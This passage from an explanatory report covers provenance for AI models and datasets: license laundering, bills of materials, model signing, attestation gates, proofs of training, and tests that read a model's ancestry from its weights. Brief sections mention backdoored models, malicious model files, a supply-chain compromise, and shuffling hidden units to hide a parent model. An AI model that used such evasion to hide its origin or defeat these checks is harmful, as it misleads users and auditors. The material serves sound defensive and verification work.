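LAION's own labels were reasonably clear. When it announced LAION-5B in 2022, it put its list of links and captions under a Creative Commons license and stated that the images remained under their own copyright. It also recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for finished products. A company that built a product anyway would have little basis for claiming that LAION had misled it. But users couldn't learn from the copyright notice who owned a given picture or on what terms they could use it, and no one could work that out by hand for 5.85 billion pictures.

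EleutherAI had included Books3 in its earlier collection, but for the Common Pile, released in June 2025, it and its partners tried to avoid the problem by choosing different material. The dataset contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues describe license laundering as a central difficulty because a search for files labeled as open would also collect works that someone other than the owner had relabeled.

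They included a source only when they were confident that the license came from the rights holder, so they left out some well-known collections. For YouTube transcripts, they hand-picked channels that publish their own openly licensed speech.

The team tested whether the remaining text was good enough by training two models with seven billion weights each. These performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which had used unlicensed text and similar amounts of computing. The result undercuts the claim that developers need unlicensed text to make a useful model, but it is much weaker evidence about the largest models, which use far more data. Some obligations also remain even when the text is carefully selected, because many open licenses require credit to the author, which a trained model does not normally give.

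## Written records: model cards, bills of materials and provenance standards

The Common Pile's builders could vet their sources because they were starting a new dataset, but most developers inherit data and base models from someone else. One proposed remedy is for each publisher to record an artifact's ancestry in a standard form that stays with it. A user several steps later could then trace that ancestry without relying on the last publisher's name.

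In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those electronics makers supply with components, explaining who collected the data, how and why. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it does badly. Both are written in prose for people to read, so a program can't easily search thousands of them for a withdrawn dataset.

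A model card on Hugging Face can open with machine-readable metadata in which the publisher lists the license, the training datasets and the base model, and states whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge. Dataset cards have similar fields for the license and any source datasets. Publishers can leave any of these fields blank. The training data field lists the names of datasets but not how much of each the publisher used, and a publisher who trained on another model's outputs usually has to mention that model in a tag or in the card's prose.

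### What an AI bill of materials contains

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's parts list. Software companies borrowed the idea so that when someone finds a flaw in a common component, each company can check which of its products contain that component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. With one, a company could have checked which of its products used LAION-5B on the day LAION withdrew the dataset.

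Most bills of materials use one of two file formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security nonprofit OWASP. The standards body Ecma International publishes CycloneDX as ECMA-424. An SPDX 3.0 record describes each model with "AI profile" fields and each dataset with "Dataset profile" fields, then connects them with named relationships such as `trainedOn`. CycloneDX lists models and datasets as components and puts a structured model card inside each model's entry.

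In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a body of national cybersecurity agencies, published a list of recommended contents. The table compares both formats with that list. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | G7 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, supplier | Name, version, supplier | Name, identifier, version, producer |
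| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` | Model hash value, dataset hash |
| License | Declared and concluded license | `licenses` | Model license, dataset license |
| Base model | `descendantOf` | `pedigree.ancestors` | Inside "Model description" |
| Training data | `trainedOn` | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | Dataset name, identifier, description |
| Collection and cleaning of the data | `dataCollectionProcess`, `dataPreprocessing` | Free text, or steps under `formulation` | Inside "Dataset provenance" |
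| Model that generated synthetic data | `generates` | Steps under `formulation` | Inside "Dataset provenance", as a method |
| Test results | `metric`, `testedOn` | `modelCard.quantitativeAnalysis` | Security and operational metrics |
| Known limits | `limitation` | `modelCard.considerations` | Inside "Model description" |

The license row is the most relevant to license laundering. SPDX's *AI* and *Dataset* require every model and dataset to have exactly one declared license and one concluded license. The declared license is the one the publisher put on the artifact, and the concluded license is the one the record's author believes applies after looking into it. A record for Books3 could have listed MIT as the declared license and "none" as the concluded license, and readers would have seen the problem. But SPDX accepts "no assertion" as an entry, so a record can satisfy the rule without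 containing any license information.

Many of the other AI fields are optional. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a list of the profile's properties, lists even a model's limitations as optional. Programs can check for such gaps. *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal for the checking tool sbomqs, matches a German government agency's suggestions to CycloneDX fields. The tool could then score a record by how many of those fields are present, but this would not detect false entries.

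### What the minimum lists leave out

The G7 list has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the record itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The elements supplement the minimum elements for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 agencies say their elements are not mandatory. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), think the list may still become a reference point for contracts and government purchasing.

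The agencies wrote the list for security, and it has no separate element for a model's ancestry. A model's parent goes under "Model description", together with the model's abilities and weaknesses. A producer could fill in that element at length and omit the base model, and a program that checks only for blanks would not detect the omission. The dataset elements require more detail than Hugging Face's fields, including how the producer obtained the data, for example by crawling the web or through a commercial agreement, and whether it includes copyrighted material. If an author doesn't know a model's version or hash, the agencies recommend entering "unknown".

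Allan Friedman, who led much of the US government's work on software bills of materials, criticizes the list in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a memo with Nick Leiserson for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They argue that the list can't set a minimum because nobody has to follow it, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They want industry, government and civil society to agree on a shorter list, and offer 21 fields as a starting point.

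Friedman and Leiserson's memo divides dataset fields into an easier and a harder group. The easier group includes a dataset's name, version, location, hash, license, sensitivity, supplier and creator. The harder group covers its underlying sources, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history, which they consider too difficult to standardize and automate broadly for now.

The harder fields hold most of the information that provenance laundering removes. The easier "data supplier" field identifies whoever handed the data over directly. For Stable Diffusion that would be LAION, and for a model trained on The Pile it would be EleutherAI. A record with only the easier fields could therefore be accurate but name only the intermediary.

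Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields that are harder to fill in and have suppliers enter a "known unknown" where they lack the information or won't share it. They expect many such entries for the most widely used models, because the largest commercial developers treat training data as a trade secret. They hope making the gaps explicit will shift norms toward disclosure.

### Where the standards stand

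The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, based its provenance standards on the needs of businesses that buy and use data. Nineteen members, including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote the first version, released in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The standards organization OASIS then took over the work, with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as sponsors. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) presents a committee draft dated May 7, 2026, meant to give companies a common way to track a dataset's origin, movement, integrity and quality. The committee approved the draft with six votes, one more than required, and public review closed on June 12. OASIS also reports that Hugging Face model cards now include the Alliance's metadata framework, although publishers still have to use it.

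A July 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, by Razvan Amironesei and Jesse Dunietz, contains one template for documenting datasets and another for models. NIST took comments until September 16 and plans to submit a final version to the US committee that works on international AI standards. The templates will be voluntary, and they don't cover whole AI systems because NIST considers documentation practice at that level less mature.

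Developers have good formats to choose from for these records, but no settled answer to how much a record must contain. In August 2025, Germany's cybersecurity agency set CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 as the minimum versions in its guideline for software bills of materials (BSI, 2025). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a draft standard based on SPDX 3 that includes the AI and Dataset profiles. Their more general standard on data provenance, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2026), reached its final draft in July.

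### An example record

Suppose that a company called Tern Software fine-tunes a model to answer customer support questions. Tern and everything else in the example are invented. It starts from someone else's base model and trains on two datasets, one of which it made with a third company's model. Without the file syntax, Tern's record might look like this:

| Component | Role | Origin | Declared terms | Hash |
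|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern-Support-7B, version 1.2 | The model itself | Fine-tuned by Tern in March 2026 | Apache-2.0 | Yes |
| Alder-7B, version 2 | Base model | Alder Labs; training data undisclosed | Custom license that forbids medical use | Yes |
| ForumHelp, January 2026 release | Training data | 80,000 questions and answers that a university copied from a public forum | CC BY-SA | Yes |
| TernSynth, version 1 | Training data | 40,000 questions and answers that Quarry-Large generated from Tern's manuals | None declared | Yes |
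| Quarry-Large, February 2026 version | Synthetic-data generator | Quarry AI, which runs the model on its own servers | Terms of service that forbid training competing models on its outputs | Not available |

For the model's concluded license, Tern enters "no assertion". A business that is thinking of using the model could then look for answers to several questions:

| Question | Answer from the record |
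|---|---|
| Whose weights does the model build on? | Alder-7B, version 2. Anything further back depends on Alder's own record. |
| The university has withdrawn ForumHelp. Are we affected? | Yes, if the withdrawal includes the January 2026 release. |
| Did another company's model influence this one? | Yes. Quarry-Large generated a third of the fine-tuning examples. |
| Is our downloaded copy the model described here? | Yes, if its hash matches. |
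| May we sell a product built on it? | Unclear, but the record shows which terms a lawyer should read. |
| Whose writing did the base model learn from? | No answer, because Alder did not disclose its data. |
| Is Tern's account of the training true? | No evidence beyond Tern's word. |

The record shows Alder's ban on medical use, the forum's share-alike terms and Quarry's restriction, none of which appear in the Apache-2.0 label alone. It doesn't establish whether all three bind the business. It also lacks the information Alder left out, as will the record of every later model built on Alder-7B.

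The record also distinguishes Alder-7B, whose weights Tern modified, from Quarry-Large, which only supplied text. The two models belong to different categories in Chang and colleagues' scheme. A company worried about hidden flaws in the weights would look into Alder-7B first, while one worried about a breach of contract might start with Quarry-Large.

### Self-declared records and the work of filling them in

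Tern wrote every entry itself, so a skeptic could fairly say that the record, like a label, contains only Tern's own claims. The G7 list distinguishes the record's author from the model's producer, so an outsider could write the record, but would depend mostly on what the producer publishes. A digital signature can show who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still have been wrong or lying.

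A detailed record is at least easier to contradict than a vague one. If Tern names the January 2026 release of ForumHelp, someone who wrote on the forum can search that release for their own posts, which they couldn't do if the card only read "trained on public web data".

Getting publishers to write records at all may be harder. Hugging Face's metadata fields are few and simple, yet most publishers don't use them to declare their training data. A list of 50 elements is unlikely to do better by itself. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes time and money, usually in proportion to its thoroughness, and can slow releases. They recommend that managers budget for it and reward it in performance reviews. This is sensible advice for companies, but it won't help much in getting hobbyists to document the models they merge.

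Software can fill in some of the records. A program can compute a hash or read a model's size from its files, and training software could log which datasets it loads. But a program can't work out from a text file who owns the text. Friedman and Leiserson mention several companies and at least two open-source projects that generate AI bills of materials automatically. The results depend on the source material, so a tool that relied on tags would inherit gaps like the one in all-MiniLM-L6-v2's tags.

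It is better to write the record while building the model, when the people who chose the data still remember their choices. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend starting early for similar reasons. Apache Sourcelume, which became a top-level project of the Apache Software Foundation in August 2026, tries to make this record-keeping part of the software process. It adds signing and a public registry to existing standards for describing datasets, according to the foundation's announcement, *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026).

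Achim Nierbeck and Jamie Goodyear, in *Tiny model, full provenance* (2026), describe Sourcelume as a specification for records, a registry that stores them and tools that turn documentation into "a build step". One type of record covers a dataset's origin, chain of custody and license. A newer type covers a model's training. In it, the producer links to the records of the datasets, gives the number of tokens (word fragments) from each and its share of the total, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that people can check claims more easily once the claims are in a common format at a permanent address, but they don't claim that Sourcelume can verify whether a licensing claim is true.

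The dataset format was tried on the DFM Mímir corpus, from the Danish Foundation Models project, and checked dataset by dataset against the tables in the corpus's own report. The result is encouraging for the format but is weaker evidence of how much work a complete record takes, because the Danish team had already done the research and compiled the tables. A tiny demonstration model is also weak evidence of this, because its builder can choose every source. Better software makes records easier to write but does little to reduce the kind of license checking that the Common Pile's team had to do. For an existing model whose builders never kept track of their sources, a complete record may be impossible.

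### The risk for honest publishers

Disclosure can also hurt the publisher. Naming Quarry-Large gives Quarry evidence that Tern may have broken its terms of service, and naming ForumHelp invites a dispute over the share-alike license. A competitor that did the same things but published only an Apache-2.0 label would appear to have fewer legal problems. Stella Biderman describes the same incentive when she complains that lawsuits have made companies more secretive about data.

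In NIST's draft, Amironesei and Dunietz warn that inaccurate documentation can expose an organization to legal risk, and they recommend leaving out information that is private, proprietary or unlawful to disclose. A cautious lawyer could conclude that a short, accurate model card is safest. Friedman and Leiserson point out that any difference a customer finds between a product and its bill of materials may be a breach of contract on its face. This makes the record more valuable to the customer, but it also gives the supplier a reason to promise as little detail as possible.

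Sourcelume's "undisclosed" entry might reduce the advantage of withholding information, since buyers could filter out models that have the entry. That only works if buyers care about documentation. There is some sign that they do. The developers whom Ajibode and colleagues surveyed rated documentation as critical much more often than they did a famous publisher. But a model that performs well may sell without documentation, as the most popular commercial models already do.

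Suppliers could also keep the full record private. Friedman and Leiserson propose that governments and other large customers first require suppliers to maintain an internal inventory and use it to answer specific questions. The payment card industry already requires an inventory of software components, and US government contractors have to certify that they don't use chips from three named Chinese companies. Similarly, Tern could confirm to a European customer that its data met certain privacy rules without showing the full list of sources.

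Friedman and Leiserson see this as temporary, partly because customers would have to trust the supplier's claim that the inventory exists and is adequate. They want it to lead to a full bill of materials, and their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum contents and another 180 to write them into purchasing rules. Until then, private records would mainly help customers with enough bargaining power to demand answers. A photographer who wants to know whether Tern used her pictures is not a customer, so such a contract would not entitle her to an answer.

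## Signed records and proofs of how a model was made

Anyone who copies the model can also edit Tern's record, and adding more fields wouldn't fix this. Readers of a copied record then can't tell who made its claims, as with the re-uploaded model card for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Many security engineers therefore think a record is worth little unless a named party has signed it. Nobody else can change a signed record unnoticed, and the signer can't easily disown it.

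The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and other companies. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) argues that every claim about a model should carry the words "as attested by identity A". The claim might be that the model has a certain hash, came from certain inputs by a certain process, or got a certain test score. A user first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting A. Losing that trust would hurt IBM, but it would matter less to a hobbyist, who can open another account.

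### Hashes and signatures

A hash, or digest, shows whether two files match but not where they came from, because someone who swaps the file on a download site can swap the published hash too. Nesbitt (2026), writing about ordinary software in *Signing is for the bad days*, notes that a stored hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded it, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes".

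A digital signature links a file to its signer. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. A program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If someone alters a single weight, the hash changes and the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a new signature that passes.

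A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer that splits text into pieces. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation that treats these files as one unit:

1. The publisher's software lists every file with its hash.
2. The publisher signs the whole list once.
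3. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.
4. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

The publisher can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account, and the service ties a short-lived key to that account. It also records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that people can add to but not quietly rewrite. A company that watches the log can notice a signature in its name that it never made. The log's operators don't check whether the signed claims are true.

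The signer's account is now the main target for theft. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that could let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. A copy signed by someone else would fail that check, but it would pass a check of only whether the signature was valid.

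### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM followed by including a signature file with each of its Granite 4.0 models, according to Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0*. IBM still calls the feature experimental. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) says the company signs all its Command models on Hugging Face.

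These are large publishers with reputations to protect, and most of Hugging Face started with almost no signing. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Those signatures used an older method, which signs edits to a repository instead of a finished model. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that they were also hard for outsiders to check, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys.

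Even when a model is signed, users often have to check the signature by hand. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models, but that users must still enforce signature checks manually when a server downloads a model. NVIDIA's own serving software compares checksums automatically, but verifying the signature is a separate step, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*.

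NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Llama 3.1, which Meta made. Users verify models in the catalog against NVIDIA's certificate, so a successful check shows that the copy is the one NVIDIA released. NVIDIA has every reason to distribute Llama faithfully, but its signature alone doesn't show that Meta produced those weights. For that, a user would need a signature from Meta or would have to trust NVIDIA's account of where it got the model. A careless reader could take the badge as proof that the model came from Meta while relying only on NVIDIA's name, much as they would without any cryptography.

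### Signing each step

A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the model was made. The in-toto framework, which was first developed to secure ordinary software, provides a format for signed statements about individual steps. Each statement contains an artifact's hash, the type of claim being made about the artifact, and the claim itself. A statement can also list another artifact's hash as an input, so a program can trace an artifact back through earlier steps.

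SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies that a statement about a software build should include who built the artifact, by what process and from what inputs. Its levels measure how hard it would be to fake the statement. At Build Level 1, the statement only has to exist and is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it, so users no longer have to rely solely on the software's author. Level 3 also requires the service to keep its signing key inaccessible to the build steps.

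An independent observer is harder to get for AI training. A company that trains on its own cluster runs the build service itself, so its signature is still the company's claim about its own work.

SLSA can also miss parts of a model's ancestry. The list of inputs is complete only on a "best-effort basis", and a build may fetch more files after it starts, so a training script could download a second dataset that the signed statement doesn't mention. Each artifact's level is also independent of its inputs' levels, so a Level 3 model can have an undocumented parent. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise nobody could reach a level until all their suppliers had.

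Adoption has been slow partly for practical reasons. A study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, cited in Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), found that the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication.

### A signed chain in three steps

Suppose that the university, Alder Labs and Tern from the earlier example all sign their work. The digests below are invented and shortened.

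| Signer | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| The university | The January 2026 release of ForumHelp has digest 4e1c and a CC BY-SA license. |
| Alder Labs | Version 2 of Alder-7B has digest 9c70. |
| Tern | Our fine-tuning run took inputs 4e1c and 9c70 and produced Tern-Support-7B 1.2, with digest 61fa. |

A business that downloads the model starts by computing its digest. If the result is 61fa, Tern's statement is about this exact model. The business then checks Tern's signature and reads the two input digests, which lead to the statements from the university and Alder. If those signatures are also valid, the business knows which dataset and base model Tern says it used, that the university and Alder released exactly those files, and that nobody has changed any of the three statements. It doesn't have to trust the website that hosted them.

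It still has only Tern's word that the run happened as described. The statement is false because it omits Tern's synthetic dataset, TernSynth, which Tern's full record listed, but every signature in the table would still verify.

A signature shows who made a statement and that the statement hasn't changed since, not that it was true. If Shawn Presser had signed Books3 together with its MIT label, the signature would still be valid today, even though the rights holders' permission was missing.

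Signed labels would make some license laundering easier to catch, though. A program could compare the university's CC BY-SA license with Tern's Apache-2.0 license and report that the terms changed at Tern's step. This check would catch category laundering, but not a first label that was wrong.

A user also can't trace the chain past an input that has no signed record. Alder signed its weights but made no statement about its training data, so that branch ends at the weights. The other branch ends at the university, which copied its questions and answers from a forum whose members signed nothing.

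Attackers can also get a valid signature without the signer's knowledge. In December 2024, someone compromised Ultralytics, a popular AI software library. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and carried valid attestations, as Nesbitt recounts. The attacker then used a leftover upload token to publish a second batch without attestations. The attestations did not protect users from the first batch, but they were very useful to investigators afterwards. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the site that distributed the library, the records showed that the first batch came through the project's normal workflow, which considerably narrowed the search.

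### A gate that checks the claims

Few people will follow these links by hand each time they download a model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose that an organization put a gate in front of its systems. Software at the gate examines the evidence for each outside artifact before anyone can train, fine-tune or deploy with it.

The three University of Glasgow researchers published the proposal in March. They consider four threats: compromised software packages, model files that run malicious code when loaded, forged or missing provenance, and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a rare input triggers). They assume that the organization can enforce its rules and keep logs, but they don't assume that suppliers will provide reliable signatures.

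The proposal pairs two kinds of claim with evidence:

| | What the supplier claims | Form of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Datasets and their digests, training code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs | in-toto statements, signed through Sigstore and tied to the model's digest |
| Release claims | Name and digest, safe file format, any embedded code, scan results, basic tests and the permissions that the model needs | A CycloneDX bill of materials with scan reports and signatures |

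The gate's software checks the file format, verifies any signatures and scans for dangerous code. It then allows the artifact, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review, and logs the reasons. In the one example Tan and colleagues work through, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the supplier would have to fix. If the organization then loads it in an isolated test environment and sees it contact an unexpected server, the gate can block the model.

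Tan and colleagues haven't tested the gate. In their four-page position paper, they plan to measure how well it works on a simulated package attack, known malicious files from Hugging Face and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that raised an alarm at everything would have perfect coverage, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless models matters just as much. They concede that scanning can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

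Their release claims don't include license terms, although a gate could check those too. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates a gate on a server cluster. The gate reads a model's bill of materials, and it rejected a validly signed model because of its license. Such a gate would improve on a programmer glancing at a model page, but it relies on the license stated in the record, so a model falsely labeled as MIT-licensed would get through.

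### Repeating the conversion

A user can sometimes check a supplier's claim by repeating the work. This is practical for quantization, which takes far less computing than training. It would also be useful there, because the company that signs the original weights usually isn't the one that makes the smaller copy people run. If the converter signs that copy, the signature shows who converted it, but a dishonest converter could validly sign a tampered copy.

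Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked how many popular model conversions an outsider could reproduce exactly from the published information. They examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the other 198 included enough information. Only 19 identified the release of the conversion software used, and none included the compiler and processor settings, for which GGUF has no field.

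Despite the result of zero out of 198, some of the files can be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. Using only the model cards, they matched none of the files in the most common format. After they worked out two kinds of missing setting, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five on another. A single compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform they tested, but increased the model's prediction error by 0.06%. Much ordinary software can already be reproduced, and over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, pass its rebuild tests.

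Reproducing a conversion checks only that step. If the original weights contain a backdoor, a faithful conversion will preserve it, and the hashes will still match.

### Hardware that reports what ran

Repeating a full training run can cost as much as the original, so few users will do it. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer. As Liu and Tsai describe it, the hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs.

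Tern could train its model on a processor that hashes the training program as it loads. The program then hashes the dataset and the base model, trains the model, and hashes the result. The processor signs these hashes with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the business checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Tern could no longer simply make up a run. It also couldn't leave out TernSynth, provided that the program records every file it reads and someone has inspected the program to confirm this.

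The business now has to trust the chipmaker and the chip's design. Researchers have broken earlier protected environments, sometimes using physical access to the machine, which a company has when it trains on its own servers. The protection also adds work, because the system has to encrypt data that ordinary training would move unencrypted, and all of the many processors in a large run need to support it.

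Long supply chains make models more work to verify. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current systems have to measure a whole model again even when fine-tuning changes only a small part of it. They also lack an efficient way to combine attestations from a base model's developer, a fine-tuner and a converter into one result that still shows who did what.

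In September 2026 OPAQUE published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that uses the hardware for a different purpose. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that a provider can use the standard to release confidential weights only to approved software on a customer's machines. This protects the provider's model from misuse but gives the customer no information about the training data. Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

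### Proofs of training

Researchers have also tried to verify training runs without special hardware. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the order of the data. A verifier then reruns a few stretches of the training and checks whether each leads from one saved set of weights to the next. The saved copies take up a lot of space, and other researchers soon found ways to forge such proofs.

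Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a test in 2023 that needs less computation. A language model does slightly better for a while on text it has just seen, so a verifier can check whether each saved copy shows this effect for the data that the trainer says came just before. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that the stated data can leave all the expected traces even when the trainer also used other data. The test is therefore better at confirming that Tern used ForumHelp than at detecting that it also used TernSynth.

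Zero-knowledge proofs offer much stronger guarantees. They let a trainer prove mathematically that a calculation followed the stated rules, without revealing the data or the weights. That would suit companies that treat their training data as a trade secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines how this could work for a model like Tern's. The trainer first publishes one digest that fixes the dataset and another that fixes the starting model, then proves that each training step used only data from that set, and combines the step proofs into one short proof. To save work, the method trains only an adapter and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

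*ZKPROV* (2025) adds an outside authority, such as a healthcare institution, that approves a dataset. A company that fine-tunes a model on that dataset can then attach proof of this to each of the model's answers without revealing the records. Users still have to trust the institution about whether the patients agreed.

The main obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights. Tern's model is 700 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, each step could take almost 12 minutes, and a training run has thousands of steps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the field as only beginning to formalize and prototype such proofs.

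Liu and Sharma's own method gives up some of that certainty for speed. At every training step, their software records a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can later remove or replace a step unnoticed. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. On a model with two billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

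The random checks are much better at catching widespread cheating than a single faked step. Suppose the software repeats each step with probability *p*, and these repeats are the only safeguard. A trainer who fakes *k* steps then escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 1%, a trainer who fakes 500 steps has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection, but one who fakes a single step has a 99% chance. A higher *p* requires more computing. The fast version also relies on the trainer not being able to take apart the scrambled software that does the signing, which is a weaker basis for trust than mathematics or a well-designed chip.

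If the record is sound, a verifier can check whether a given text was in the training data and whether the trainer used anything undeclared. In the fully open setting, the verifier can also confirm that a text was left out. These checks would expose Tern's omission of TernSynth. But the verifier needs the exact weights that the run started from, which for Tern are Alder-7B's, so Tern's record would cover only the fine-tuning. Alder would have had to record its own training as it happened, and it can't supply the missing part now without training the model again.

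## Tests that read a model's ancestry from its weights or answers

Alder-7B's weights are available even without a training record, and training leaves traces in them. Some researchers therefore want to measure a model's ancestry instead of relying on its maker's account. They argue that a maker may leave out a parent, by accident or on purpose, and that changing a model card is much easier than removing a parent's traces from billions of weights. Cisco, which released a free testing tool in 2026, warns that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy. Cisco also mentions Composer 2, which the software company Cursor built partly on a Chinese model.

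The choice of test depends mainly on access to the models. Someone who can download both models can compare their weights, but someone testing a chatbot on a company's website can only send it text and read its answers. The table lists five tests of whether a suspect model is related to a possible parent.

| Test | Access to the suspect model | What else the tester needs | Basis for the false-alarm rate |
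|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-unit shuffling | Weights | The possible parent's weights | Exact calculation |
| Fine-tuning trajectory | Weights | The parent's weights, its starting weights and known family trees to learn from | Trials on known pairs |
| Model Provenance Kit | Weights | The parent's weights, or its entry in a catalog | Trials on known pairs |
| Training-order test | Probabilities that the model gives to chosen texts | The parent's training texts, in order | Exact calculation |
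| Stemma | Written answers | The parent's probabilities for each answer, and an unrelated model | Trials on known pairs |

### Shuffling the hidden units

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random starting weights. Their test uses the hidden units, the thousands of small calculating elements inside each layer of a model. The order of these units is arbitrary. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with the weights that connect them to the rest of the model, doesn't change the model's answers.

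The order is also arbitrary when training begins. Developers fill a new model with random numbers, and the usual training methods treat every unit alike. A training run could therefore just as easily have produced the same model with its units in any other order. This gives the tester a comparison set without any retraining:

1. Measure how similar model A's weights are to model B's, position by position.
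2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random, and measure how similar the shuffled copy is to B.
3. Repeat the second step until there are *T* copies.
4. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is. Call this number *c*.

If the models are unrelated, the original order of A's units has no special connection to B, so the original is no more likely than any of the copies to be the most similar to B. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A, and shuffling destroys the resemblance. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated, is (1 + *c*) / (*T* + 1). With 99 copies, none as similar to B as the original, it is 1/100, or 0.01.

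This p-value is exact because the tester doesn't have to estimate how similar unrelated models usually are. It also holds whatever data the developers used, so two companies that trained on the same web pages would be no more likely to be falsely matched than two that trained on completely different text.

Getting a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a faster method. They pair each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B, then check how closely the pairing follows the original order. A known formula gives the p-value, which is the probability that a random pairing would follow that order at least as closely. The p-values from all the layers can then be combined into one.

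The researchers tried this on 21 public models that share the architecture of Meta's seven-billion-weight Llama models. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The shortcut gave all 69 a p-value below about 10^−308, too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had further trained a descendant of Llama 2. In total, Llemma was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, over a third of the original amount. Separately, the test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

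Comparing the models' predictions for the next word would have been misleading, because Llama 2's predictions are closer to those of the original LLaMA, which Meta trained separately, than to those of Code Llama, which was built from Llama 2.

To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The shortcut's p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, which is consistent with the models being unrelated.

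The exact test has a serious weakness: anyone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units before releasing the model. Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust version that uses two sets of weights in each layer whose units have to stay in the same order as each other. The tester pairs up the two models' units once from each set and checks whether the pairings agree. A shuffle changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree.

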